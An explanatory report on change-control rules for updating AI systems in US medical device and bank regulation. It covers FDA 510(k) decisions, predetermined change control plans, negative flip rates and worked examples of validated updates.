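# Change-control rules for updating AI in regulated medicine and finance

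## What is change control, and why is AI hard to fit into it?

Change control is a procedure for deciding on, testing, approving and recording a change to a system before the change takes effect. Makers of medicines and medical devices have long had to follow such procedures, and banks apply comparable ones to the models they use to grant loans or detect fraud. These procedures are needed because a test gives evidence about a system as it was when tested, so after a change someone has to work out how much of that evidence still holds.

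A factory that presses tablets may want to buy one of its powders from a new supplier. The new powder meets the same written specification, but its grains may be slightly coarser, which could make the tablets dissolve more slowly. Annex 15 of the EU guidelines on good manufacturing practice calls for a written procedure for handling such a change. Staff first assess what the new powder could affect, including the quality of the tablets, earlier test work and the medicine's regulatory status. They then plan any new tests the assessment shows are needed, and the responsible people review the data before giving final approval. Where appropriate, someone checks afterwards that the change has worked.

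Annex 15 also covers the design space, a range of materials and process settings that a manufacturer can propose and the regulator can approve. Movement within that range does not count as a change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach in AI regulation with its predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lets a device manufacturer later make the changes listed in the plan without a new submission.

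A firm that changes a product first and gathers evidence later can find itself without the data a regulator requires. Hospitals use the Alaris infusion pump to deliver fluids, drugs and blood. The American company Becton Dickinson (BD) acquired it in 2015, as MedTech Dive reported. According to the SEC (2024), the US securities regulator, BD determined in 2016 that software changes to the pump required FDA clearance. BD lacked the necessary data, and generating them would have delayed new features, so it kept selling the pump. The SEC found that sales continued until early 2020, while the pump still had software flaws that posed safety risks to patients. BD agreed to pay $175 million without admitting or denying the findings, and obtained clearance for an updated pump in 2023. The penalty was for misleading investors, so the case is poor evidence of how strictly the FDA enforces change control.

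### Verification, validation and regression

FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) distinguishes verification from validation, though many engineers use the terms interchangeably. The agency still publishes the guidance, although the quality regulation behind it changed in February 2026. Verification shows that the output of a development step meets that step's requirements. Validation is the broader finding, based on objective evidence, that the software suits its users' needs and intended use and can do so consistently. A pump program that exactly reproduces a dosing table passes verification, but it should fail validation if the table is wrong for infants and the hospital treats them. Bank supervisors use "validation" in much the same way, to mean an evaluation of whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie.

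Revalidation repeats this work, in whole or in part, after a change. The FDA holds that manufacturers must re-establish the software's validation status after any change, even a small one, because a local edit can affect the whole system. The manufacturer analyses what the edit could affect, then does regression testing, which means rerunning cases the program passed before and comparing the new results with the old. Of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998, the FDA attributed 242 to software failures, and in 192 of those (79%) a change made after the product's first release had introduced the defect. Those figures are old and come from conventional code, but they explain why regulators worry about updates to a product as much as its first release.

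The software industry calls a decline after an update a "regression", as *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes. For AI, the useful term is "behavioural regression", meaning a behaviour that was acceptable before an update and is worse after it, even if average performance rose. A doctor or a complaints officer who has learned which tasks a tool handles dependably may have no warning that it has become less dependable at one of them.

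### Permission before sale and supervision of use

Regulators step in at different points in medicine and banking. A medical device manufacturer generally needs the FDA's permission before selling any but the lowest-risk devices, and applies through a marketing submission. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) describes the routes: a 510(k) for a low- to moderate-risk device with a comparable product already legally on the market, a De Novo request where there is no such product, and premarket approval (PMA) for high-risk devices. The permission applies to a particular device with a particular intended use. Besides the technical question, an update therefore raises the legal question of whether the existing permission still covers the altered product.

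US guidance on bank models does not require regulators to approve a model before a bank uses it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, succeeds SR 11-7 and makes each bank responsible for choosing practices that suit its risks. It does not cover generative AI. The guidance is not binding, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the national-bank supervisor's notice of the same guidance, went to bank chief executives and to "All Examining Personnel", which reflects how the system works. Banks manage their models, and examiners assess how well they do so. While the FDA can keep a weak device off the market, a bank may learn only in a later examination, after months of use, that its checks on an update were inadequate.

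### A product on someone else's model

Many AI products now use a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that firms can build many different products on. The FDA observed in 2024 that the developers of these models typically do not make them for an individual product or intend them as medical devices. Other companies usually adapt them. Two hypothetical products that use the same vendor's model show the consequences.

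One is a triage assistant that a device manufacturer sells to clinics with the FDA's authorisation. A patient types in their symptoms, the software generates follow-up questions, and a nurse receives a suggested level of urgency: emergency care, an appointment that day, a routine appointment or care at home. The FDA concentrates its oversight on software like this, which analyses an individual patient's case and gives a professional a specific recommendation. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary of an FDA discussion paper, underestimating urgency delays care, while overestimating it leads to unnecessary care, anxious patients and declining trust in the tool.

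The other is a complaint-handling assistant that a bank assembled for its staff. It sorts incoming complaints by subject and urgency, flags for a specialist team any that allege fraud or discrimination, and drafts a reply for an employee to edit and send. The category labels go straight into the bank's case-management software, so a label in the wrong format can cause as much trouble as a wrong label.

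Each product has a vendor, which supplies the model, and a deployer, the regulated firm that answers for the finished product or use. Here the deployers are the device manufacturer and the bank. After them come a professional user and a patient or customer. The power to change the system, the ability to see a change and the responsibility for the result do not sit together:

| Party | What it can change | What it can see | What it answers for |
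|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The model, its own filters, the serving software | Its own changes, but little of how each product depends on them | Chiefly its contract with the deployer |
| Deployer (manufacturer or bank) | Instructions, documents, tools, its own filters, the choice of model | Its own changes, the outputs, and whatever the vendor discloses | The finished product or use |
| Professional user (nurse or complaints officer) | Whether to follow or override an output | Individual outputs | Their own professional decision |
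| Patient or customer | What they type | The advice or reply they receive | Nothing in the system |

In guidance that predates generative AI, the FDA wrote that a device manufacturer using off-the-shelf software "gives up software life cycle control, but still bears the responsibility" for the device. A foundation model makes that responsibility harder to meet, because the manufacturer may be unable to obtain details of the model's architecture, training method or data, and a change in those data could bias the device's performance without any action by the manufacturer. Banks have met the same obstacle with conventional vendor models. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a bank may never receive the code, data or methodology, but still considers validation of the vendor's product an important part of managing the risk.

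### The parts that can change

The nurse sees the triage assistant as one product, but it has at least six parts, which different people can change on different days.

The vendor controls the weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to compute every response. It also runs the serving software and hardware, which take in requests and divide the computation among processors. The deployer controls the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that precedes every conversation. In the triage assistant, it might include an instruction to treat chest pain with breathlessness as an emergency. Retrieval sources are documents, such as clinical guidelines or the bank's fee schedule, that the software searches for relevant passages to add to the model's input. Tools are other programs the model can call, for example an appointment calendar or a customer's account record. Filters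 block or alter unsuitable inputs and outputs. Either side may have them, and often both do. Hall Render's similar list from the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper also includes the user interface and the orchestration logic, which is the code that decides which step runs when.

Changing one part of a system can alter the effect of another part that stays the same. *AI Assurance* (2026) treats a prompt as a "behavioural specification", which a new model may interpret more strictly or more loosely than the old one did. The bank's engineers could keep the same instructions and still get different drafts. A single question may also use the model several times. In a typical business application, a query may go through a safety check, intent classification, rewriting, answer generation from retrieved documents and formatting. Each of these steps needs validating again when the underlying model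 changes.

Deployers often cannot tell which part of an AI system has changed. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, ran 25 programming prompts three to five times each on several of Anthropic's Claude models. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, under the same model name. Chishti and colleagues suspected an unannounced infrastructure change, but with so few runs, chance could explain the result about as well. They acknowledge that new weights, a revised safety policy, different serving software and ordinary randomness can all look alike from outside.

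### When is it still the same system?

Regression testing developed around programs that always return the same output for the same input. If the output changes after an edit, the edit is the likely cause. Generative products weaken this method in two ways.

Generative AI devices can accept inputs with no natural boundary. A conventional triage form might offer 40 tick-boxes, and a tester could sample the combinations sensibly. A patient who types freely can describe an old injury, a new medicine and a family history in one misspelt sentence that no developer anticipated. In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA concedes that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit these devices, since the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test in practice (quoted in RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework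 for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026). FDA describes the paper as a basis for discussion only, so it does not yet set a rule on this problem.

Open-ended output also makes it harder to define what the product is for. The FDA's 2024 example is a tool that summarises a consultation. If the tool invents a diagnosis the doctor never raised, it has gone from summarising to diagnosing, even though its label and code have not changed.

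The software's answers can also vary when nobody has changed it. Vendors commonly let it choose each next word partly at random, but answers can differ even without that setting. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* documents significant differences in responses when only the number or version of the processors, or the size of the batch in which they handled requests, changed. Engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines looked for the cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They multiplied the same matrices a thousand times on one processor and got results identical to the last bit, so the hardware was not simply erratic. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, they attribute the variation mainly to server load. A server batches requests that arrive together, and the size of the batch, which varies with traffic, affects how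 sums are rounded. An early rounding difference can change one word, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. The triage assistant could in principle give different advice on a busy Monday than on a quiet Sunday.

A deployer can reduce the number of moving parts by using a pinned version, a named release that the vendor undertakes not to replace until it is retired. That still leaves the question of what "no worse" means once the model does change. Identical outputs are too much to ask. Average accuracy is too little, because it can rise while particular cases are lost. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, give the example of a question about the loudest animal on Earth, which an older version of the open model Qwen answered correctly (the blue whale) and its successor got wrong (the howler monkey). Such a case, right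 before and wrong after, is a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong:

NFR = P(new version wrong | old version right)

Suppose the old version answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. The new version gets 40 of those 800 wrong, or 5%, but correctly answers 60 of the 200 that the old one missed. Its overall score rises from 80% to 82%, so a report of the average alone would show the improvement but not the 40 new errors.

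Random variation complicates even this count. If both versions answer a question correctly 80% of the time, comparing one run from each will show a negative flip in 16% of cases (0.8 × 0.2) even though nothing has changed. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) dealt with this by running 900 public test questions 50 times on each of three successive OpenAI models. It counted a question as changed only if the difference was statistically significant and the success rate had moved by at least 20 percentage points. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on 300 instruction-following tasks rose by 1.9 points. Of those tasks, 34 reliably improved, 25 reliably got worse, and 74 were still inconclusive after 50 runs per model. The tasks were general, so these figures do not estimate how often a clinical or banking product would get worse, but they give some idea of how much testing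 it takes to find out.

Whether an update makes a model worse also depends on the product. When Xu and Wu compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks, the newer model scored 3.9 points lower under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points lower under looser scoring that allowed for differences in surface format. An employee editing a draft reply might never notice such differences, but the bank's case-management software could reject a label that isn't in the exact form it requires.

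## When does a changed medical AI need new FDA permission?

A manufacturer that changes a device initially decides for itself whether it needs new FDA permission. The rule depends on how the device reached the market. For a device with a 510(k), federal regulation requires a new 510(k) if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change to its intended use. The same rule applies to devices that entered the market through a De Novo request, unless they are exempt. High-risk devices with premarket approval need a supplement to that approval for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, even if the effect is not significant, unless an exception applies.

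The FDA explains in *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) that a significant effect can be a beneficial one. A manufacturer that retrains a model to catch many more tumours intends to affect the device's effectiveness, and will probably need a new 510(k) even if every test shows an improvement. Developers mostly retrain models to make them better, so the default rule could send them back to the FDA for nearly every worthwhile update. They could not legally sell the updated version until the agency cleared it.

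### The FDA's sequence of questions

For software, the FDA has turned the 510(k) rule into a short series of questions. They do not cover devices with premarket approval. The right-hand column below applies each question to the triage assistant.

| Question | If the answer is yes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect? | Record the reasoning | A security patch to the login page |
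| 2. Does it only return the device to the specification the FDA last cleared? | Record the reasoning | A repair to a fault that kept urgent cases off the nurse's screen |
| 3a. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the existing safeguards do not control? | A new 510(k) is likely | Patients can now skip the follow-up questions |
| 3b. Does it add or alter a safeguard needed to prevent serious harm? | A new 510(k) is likely | A rewrite of the instruction to treat chest pain with breathlessness as an emergency |
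| 4. Could it significantly affect clinical function or performance tied to the intended use? | A new 510(k) is likely | Retraining to separate urgent from routine cases more accurately |

If the answer is no throughout, the manufacturer records its analysis and goes ahead.

Serious harm here means death, permanent impairment, or an injury that needs professional treatment. Engineers normally rate a risk by combining the severity of a harm with its probability. But the FDA considers software failures systematic, so traditional statistics cannot give their probability. When nobody can estimate the overall chance of harm, the FDA tells manufacturers to rate the risk by severity alone. Manufacturers also rate the risk as if there were no safeguards. A triage tool that might miss a heart attack will therefore rate as a serious risk however rarely it does so, and the question is then whether the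 safeguards in the cleared version still control that risk.

If a manufacturer concludes before testing that a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it must submit a new 510(k), even if routine testing produces no unexpected results. If it concludes that the change could not have such an effect, but testing then produces unexpected results, it must go through the questions again.

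The FDA also guards against gradual decline by having the manufacturer compare each new version with the most recently cleared device, not just with the version it replaces. Suppose five successive updates each lower sensitivity by half a percentage point. Each drop looks minor compared with the previous version, but the manufacturer has to assess the full 2.5-point drop from the device the FDA reviewed.

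A patch, a hot fix and a "tweak" all count as design changes, and the manufacturer must document them even if it submits nothing to the FDA. An FDA investigator can ask for those records, but otherwise the reasoning stays inside the company. BD's 2016 conclusion about its infusion pump was one such internal judgement. The FDA also expects manufacturers to know which versions of off-the-shelf software their devices contain, even if the 510(k) never listed them. That would be hard for a manufacturer whose product calls a foundation model without pinning the version.

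### Software outside device law

FDA change control applies only to devices, and some clinical software is not one. In 2016 Congress added section 520(o) to the device statute, and part of it excludes certain software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA gives its current reading in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of that document, software must meet four conditions to fall outside the law:

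- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace or continuous glucose readings.
- It works from medical information, for example symptoms, a single blood result or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

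The FDA issued this version of the guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing one that was three weeks old. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, noted that the FDA released the earlier version without public comment. They also noted that it did not specifically mention artificial intelligence, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to encourage AI innovation. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), found that the guidance kept many existing policies and was not a fundamental shift toward deregulation.

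Software that gives the professional one specific answer, instead of options to weigh, fails the third condition and is legally a device. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The developer can then change the product without an FDA submission, though the agency can revise this policy.

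The triage assistant probably remains a regulated device. Patients use it directly, whereas the exclusion covers support for health professionals. It also deals with emergencies, and the FDA's examples suggest that urgency matters. The enforcement policy can cover a tool that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. Software that analyses medical images is always a device.

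An update can bring a product under full FDA oversight. In another of the FDA's paired examples, the agency leaves alone software that drafts a summary and a diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's written findings, but fully oversees the same software if it also analyses the image. A developer could therefore replace the first product's language model every week without any FDA change control, then need its first marketing submission when it offered image reading as a feature. A new model's ability to read images would not obviously trigger that requirement by itself, because the test is what the developer intends the software to do.

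### From a discussion paper to a statute

In an April 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed a way for manufacturers to avoid repeated submissions. A manufacturer would describe its planned changes and how it would test them in the original application, and the agency would review them together with the device. The proposal used risk categories from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum and asked the public 18 questions. The FDA made the idea a priority in an action plan in January 2021.

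In December 2022, Congress gave predetermined change control plans a legal basis in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4). A manufacturer needs no new 510(k) or supplement for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The section covers devices with or without AI.

Two of the conditions on a change-control plan stop it from lowering the standard for the first version. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot get a weak product onto the market by promising to retrain it. Also, only the version that the FDA cleared or approved can serve as a predicate, which is a product already on sale with which a 510(k) applicant compares its own. If versions later changed under the plan also counted, a competitor could claim equivalence to one that no FDA reviewer had seen.

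The FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and a final text, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found few differences between the two, the most noteworthy being that the title now covered all AI and not only machine learning. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. Its page for the reissue describes the same three-part plan and the same routes to market, and lists no changes from the December text. The December text took its definition of AI from an executive order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025, as the GAO, the audit office of Congress, records. It is unclear whether that prompted the reissue. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a law firm's outline of the August version, describes the same limit on intended use and the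 same need for a new submission when a change does not meet the plan's criteria.

The FDA still expects a manufacturer with a plan to generate the information it would otherwise have submitted, but the manufacturer keeps that information in its own records. The agency reviews the methods and pass marks in advance, and does not see the results before patients and doctors start using the new version. It therefore relies much more on the manufacturer's internal quality system. If that system breaks the rules, the FDA must refuse a plan submitted with a high-risk device. For a 510(k) device, it can withhold clearance only if the failings are substantially likely to create a serious risk to health.

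### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists the planned changes. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes, each with a reason, a performance specification and a test that will show whether it worked. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, and whether updates will be the same for every copy or may differ between hospitals. It has to say whether a person will decide on each update or the software will install it automatically. The FDA will consider automatic updates, including those of devices that continue to learn in use, but sees them as more complex and suggests limiting how much they can change the device.

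The second part, the modification protocol, is the longest, and covers four subjects for every change on the list.

The manufacturer first explains how it will manage data, including where new data will come from, how well they will represent the patients who use the device, and who will decide the right answer for each case. It has to keep the test data away from the people developing the model. Test data should generally also come from several sites that supplied none of the training data, since a model can learn the quirks of one hospital's equipment. The FDA also asks what will happen if the manufacturer reuses test cases. Developers learn a little more about the test each time, so a later version may pass partly because they have adjusted the model to it.

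For retraining, the manufacturer identifies which parts of the software may change and what will trigger it, such as a set amount of new data or a measured drift in the inputs. It must justify any change to the model's architecture. The triage assistant's manufacturer could not make these commitments because it gets its model from a vendor instead of training its own.

Performance evaluation covers the measurements, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria, which a new version must meet before release. The FDA wants each version compared with both the original device and the last modified one. Performance could decline gradually if each version were compared only with the last, and later improvements could be lost if it were compared only with the original. The tests should cover the whole device, including functions the manufacturer did not mean to change, and the FDA asks how the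 manufacturer will make sure that improving one measure doesn't make another unacceptably worse.

Update procedures cover installation, notice to users and monitoring after release. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider how they will trace adverse events to particular updates and whether they could restore an earlier version. They should also consider whether to rerun old patient data through the new model and tell anyone if the results differ in a way that matters clinically. These questions are not fixed requirements, so manufacturers may answer them differently in their plans.

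The third part is the impact assessment. The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, then considers how the changes interact and their combined effect. Changes that are harmless separately may cause harm together. For example, retraining to catch more abnormalities and adding support for a new type of scanner might each slightly increase false alarms. If a hospital receives both changes, its radiologists could start ignoring the alerts.

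The FDA reviews the plan as part of the marketing submission and can ask for revisions. If the FDA still finds the plan deficient, the manufacturer can withdraw the plan and obtain permission for the device alone.

### Which changes a plan can cover

The FDA describes three types of change that may be suitable. The manufacturer can improve measured performance by retraining on more data of the same kind. It can extend the device's inputs, usually to new makes or models of equipment that produce the same type of signal. A limited new input, such as the patient's age, may also qualify. Finally, the manufacturer can improve or specialise the device for a particular group within the population the device already serves. Every change must aim to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, and the manufacturer must be able to test it.

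A planned change must not alter the device's intended use, which is its general purpose. In most cases, it should not alter the indications for use either, which name the condition and the patients the device is for. Section 515C does not mention intended use, but the FDA derives this limit from the section's conditions on safety, effectiveness and, for a 510(k) device, continued equivalence to the predicate, which requires the same intended use. The limits also have a practical basis. The FDA can judge in advance whether a proposed test would detect a loss of accuracy at a known task, but it considers most changes to the indications too difficult to assess this way because a new use brings new ways for patients to be harmed.

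The FDA illustrates this with a hypothetical intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. The retrained model has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as before, but it can now also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this ability because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

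In a second example, a device for examining skin lesions can move to new smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specification. It cannot move to a heat-sensing camera, because the plan does not include one. The manufacturer also cannot offer the device directly to patients, even with the same model and photographs, because the plan covers only the risks of use by a doctor.

### Versions, labels and notice to users

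Users may not know that a device now behaves differently if its name hasn't changed. The FDA therefore wants the label to state that the device has an authorised plan and that software updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the label should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance, and explain how users will learn of further changes, perhaps through a version history.

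If a device carries a unique device identifier, each new version needs a new one, which should help investigators match an incident to the software that was running. The plan has its own title and version number, which the FDA cites in the letter authorising the device. The agency also recommends a public summary of the planned changes, the tests and the required performance, though manufacturers can leave out trade secrets.

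A label should not describe an update that users do not yet have. The FDA considers such a label misleading, and a false claim that the update is already in place could make the device "misbranded", which is unlawful.

Much of this is recommended rather than required, although the statute lets the FDA require labelling and notification as part of a plan. In its guidance, the FDA asks only whether users will have the chance to read the new label before an update or to opt out. Users have no right under the guidance to refuse an update, so a radiologist may get careful notice of a change but have no say in when it arrives.

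### Retraining an image reader for new machines

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices reads chest X-rays of hospital patients who have feeding tubes. A tube meant for the stomach can end up in the lung, so the software moves suspicious images to the front of the radiologist's queue. The manufacturer validated it on particular X-ray machines and has a plan that permits retraining for others. The FDA's example uses letters in place of performance figures, so the numbers below are hypothetical.

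Sensitivity is the share of misplaced tubes that the software flags, and specificity is the share of correctly placed tubes that it does not flag. The original device has a sensitivity of 92%. The manufacturer now wants to support machines from maker C, and later from maker D. For each maker, it collects 1,000 test images from hospitals that supplied no training data. Of these, 400 show a misplaced tube and 600 show a correctly placed one. Three radiologists determine whether the tube in each image is misplaced.

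The plan sets its main thresholds on the lower limit of a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the worst performance consistent with the test results. A version that scores well on only a handful of images will not pass, because a small sample produces a low limit. Two subgroups have their own thresholds. The last check tests whether the software has become worse at reading images from the original machines, using a separate set of 400 that show misplaced tubes.

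| Check | Threshold in the plan | Version for maker C | Version for maker D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Lower limit at least 88% | 93.0% (limit 90.1%) | 94.0% (limit 91.2%) |
| Specificity | Lower limit at least 86% | 91.0% (limit 88.4%) | 90.0% (limit 87.3%) |
| Sensitivity, patients aged 75 and over | At least 88% | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 111 of 120 (92.5%) |
| Sensitivity, images with other tubes or wires | At least 88% | 81 of 90 (90.0%) | 74 of 90 (82.2%) |
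| Change in sensitivity on the original machines | Lower limit no worse than −3 points | +0.5 points (limit −1.6) | 0.0 points (limit −2.2) |

The version for maker C passes every check. The manufacturer records the results, updates the label, tells its users and releases the software without a new submission. On the original machines, this version finds ten misplaced tubes that the old one missed and misses eight that the old one found. It still passes despite those eight negative flips because this plan limits only the net change.

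The version for maker D has the highest overall sensitivity of the three, but it fails because it misses 16 of the 90 misplaced tubes in images that also show other tubes or wires. These images are likely to come from some of the sickest patients. The manufacturer could have released this version if the plan had set a threshold only for overall sensitivity.

The FDA wants the protocol to state in advance what happens after a failed test. The manufacturer records the failure and does not implement the change, unless it investigates and finds a cause unrelated to the plan. For example, if a hospital had accidentally exported those 90 images at low resolution, the manufacturer could correct the error and test again. If the model does confuse one tube with another, the manufacturer has to stop. Without this rule, a manufacturer could keep repeating the test until the model passed by chance.

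A poor version can still pass by chance. With only 90 images in the subgroup, a model that truly finds 85% of the misplaced tubes would reach the 88% threshold about one time in five. A larger subgroup would reduce that risk, but misplaced tubes are uncommon and the images take time to collect. The FDA asks how the manufacturer will choose its sample sizes but doesn't prescribe any.

The manufacturer can leave maker D's machines unsupported without breaching the plan. It might also gather more images of patients with several tubes and retrain, preferably with new test cases. It cannot simply lower the subgroup threshold to 80%, because the threshold is part of the authorised plan, and changing the plan generally requires a new marketing submission.

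### Departing from the plan

A manufacturer has to follow the authorised method even if the new version performs well. Suppose one of the three radiologists drops out and the remaining two decide the correct answers. The new version might pass every threshold, but the manufacturer would still have used a different reference standard from the one the FDA authorised. In the FDA's example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. Its plan allows the retraining, but it has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new submission.

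Guidance does not bind manufacturers, but the statute gives an authorised plan legal force. The FDA says that departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", the statute's terms for products that companies may not ship across state lines. Both terms can apply even if the device has not hurt anyone. The FDA can seize the products or seek a court injunction. It strongly encourages manufacturers that think a departure is too minor to matter to make that case to its reviewers.

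The FDA has to find out about an improper update before it can act. A manufacturer that later seeks permission for another change should summarise the updates it has already made under the plan, but the agency does not intend to review again whether those updates were adequate. An improper update could therefore remain in use until an inspector reads the test records or the device's errors draw attention.

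## How much have predetermined plans been used, and what do they contain?

Most AI devices still reach the US market without a PCCP. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, searched FDA databases and found 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan. The first plan dates from the third quarter of 2023, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), a news report on the study.

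The researchers also looked for four elements of each plan. They found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83%, arrangements for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. They found all four for 72%. Among plans that provided for notice, 70% used the label or instructions for use, a third used notices in the software itself, 30% used direct contact with users and 18% used release notes. The FDA's guidance calls for a protocol and an impact assessment in every plan, so the plans probably contained the missing elements but manufacturers did not make them public.

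The study did not count updates made under the plans, so it cannot show how many manufacturers used theirs. The 794 devices may also include many whose makers never intended a significant change. Nearly two of the three years came before the FDA issued its final guidance in December 2024.

### Three authorised plans

Public summaries of three devices show how much the plans can differ. Apple's irregular-rhythm feature uses an Apple Watch to look for signs of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. The FDA cleared its plan in July 2023, and Innolitics' *Tachogram classification algorithm and confirmation cycle algorithm* reproduces the letter and summary. Imvaria's Fibresolve analyses lung scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which is lung scarring with no known cause. The FDA cleared its plan in November 2025 (FDA, 2025). MIM Software's Contour ProtégéAI+ outlines organs on scans,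 for example to plan radiotherapy. The FDA cleared version 2.0 with a plan on 27 March 2026 (FDA, 2026), and GE HealthCare announced the clearance in June (GE HealthCare, 2026).

| Device | Changes the plan allows | Comparison | Published pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's irregular-rhythm feature | Retraining; a new threshold for calling a pulse recording irregular; a new rule for when to alert the wearer | The version cleared with the plan | "Substantial equivalence", with no figure |
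| Fibresolve | A new model architecture; new training data; extra inputs alongside the scan | The prior version | Non-inferiority, with no figure |
| Contour ProtégéAI+ | New models for CT and MR scans; retraining; new or reused models for cone-beam CT scans from three Elekta systems | The latest release that outlines the same organ | Numerical limits on the error in each outline |

Apple's plan is the narrowest. The feature first classifies short recordings of the pulse, then alerts the wearer if enough of them in a given period are irregular. Apple may retrain the classifier only if it keeps the same architecture and number of parameters, and a change to either step must not alter the other. The test data must meet minimum requirements for age, sex, race and skin tone, based on the US population.

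A retrained classifier has to match the cleared version's sensitivity and specificity. For a new alert rule, the published test covers only positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. A stricter rule would tend to raise that share but miss more people with the condition, and the summary's table of changes lists no test for these additional misses.

MIM's summary has many more numbers. Its first measure is the Dice score, which compares the software's outline (A) with an expert's (B):

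Dice = 2 × (overlap of A and B) / (size of A + size of B)

A score of 1 means that the outlines match exactly, and 0 means that they do not overlap. The second measure is the mean distance to agreement, roughly the average gap between the two edges. Users also rate each outline from 1 (unusable) to 5 (usable as it is). The pass mark is an average of 3, the rating for an outline that needs minor edits that take less time than starting from scratch.

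Under the plan, the gap must be below 3 mm. For newly added structures, the Dice score must exceed 0.5 for small structures, 0.65 for medium-sized ones and 0.8 for large ones. For a retrained model, MIM bases the Dice threshold on the product's published past performance. To pass on either measure, the new outline must also be statistically no worse than the latest release's.

However, an outline needs to pass only two of the three tests. MIM used the same rule for version 2.0, whose outlines of the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross, passed despite an average user rating of only 2.6 because they matched the comparison software on both measurements. An outline from a retrained model could overlap less well than its predecessor and still go into the product if it passed the other two tests.

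MIM also estimates how much editing clinicians would have to do on each model's output as a whole, and compares results across subgroups such as age groups and scanner makes. These comparisons can use very little data. For version 2.0, the company reported non-inferiority for structures with as few as three samples.

When an update is ready, MIM will send customers the release notes so they can decide whether to install it. This gives customers more choice than the FDA's guidance requires.

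The FDA's guidance favours comparing an update with both the original device and the last version, but Apple's published tests compare updates only with a fixed version. MIM and Imvaria compare each update with the version before it and rely on separate performance targets to stop a series of small losses from adding up.

All these summaries were written at authorisation, so they cannot show which updates followed or how well they worked. Some contain much less detail. Medtech Insight's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* found only sparse information about the plan for a Merit Medical product that blocks blood vessels.

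### An update made under a plan

Imvaria has published the results of one update to Fibresolve. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares the device's second version with its first. Imvaria's chief executive is a co-author. According to the paper, the plan came with the device's original authorisation, but the FDA's 2025 summary describes the plan as an addition.

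The first version used only the CT scan. The second also considers age, sex and forced vital capacity, the volume of air a patient can forcefully breathe out. If any of these is missing, the software uses the first version. The protocol required Imvaria to show that neither sensitivity nor specificity had fallen by more than 10 percentage points, a figure that does not appear in the FDA's summary.

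Both versions analysed scans from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The old version found 34 of the 83 and the new one found 37, so sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%. Specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. The lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals were a fall of 1.2 points in sensitivity and 0.5 points in specificity, so the update passed easily. Both intervals also included zero, so the improvements could be due to chance.

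The versions disagreed about ten patients. The published figures imply that the new version corrected eight wrong results but got two wrong that the old version had right. The old version had 222 results right, so those two negative flips give a negative flip rate of about 0.9%.

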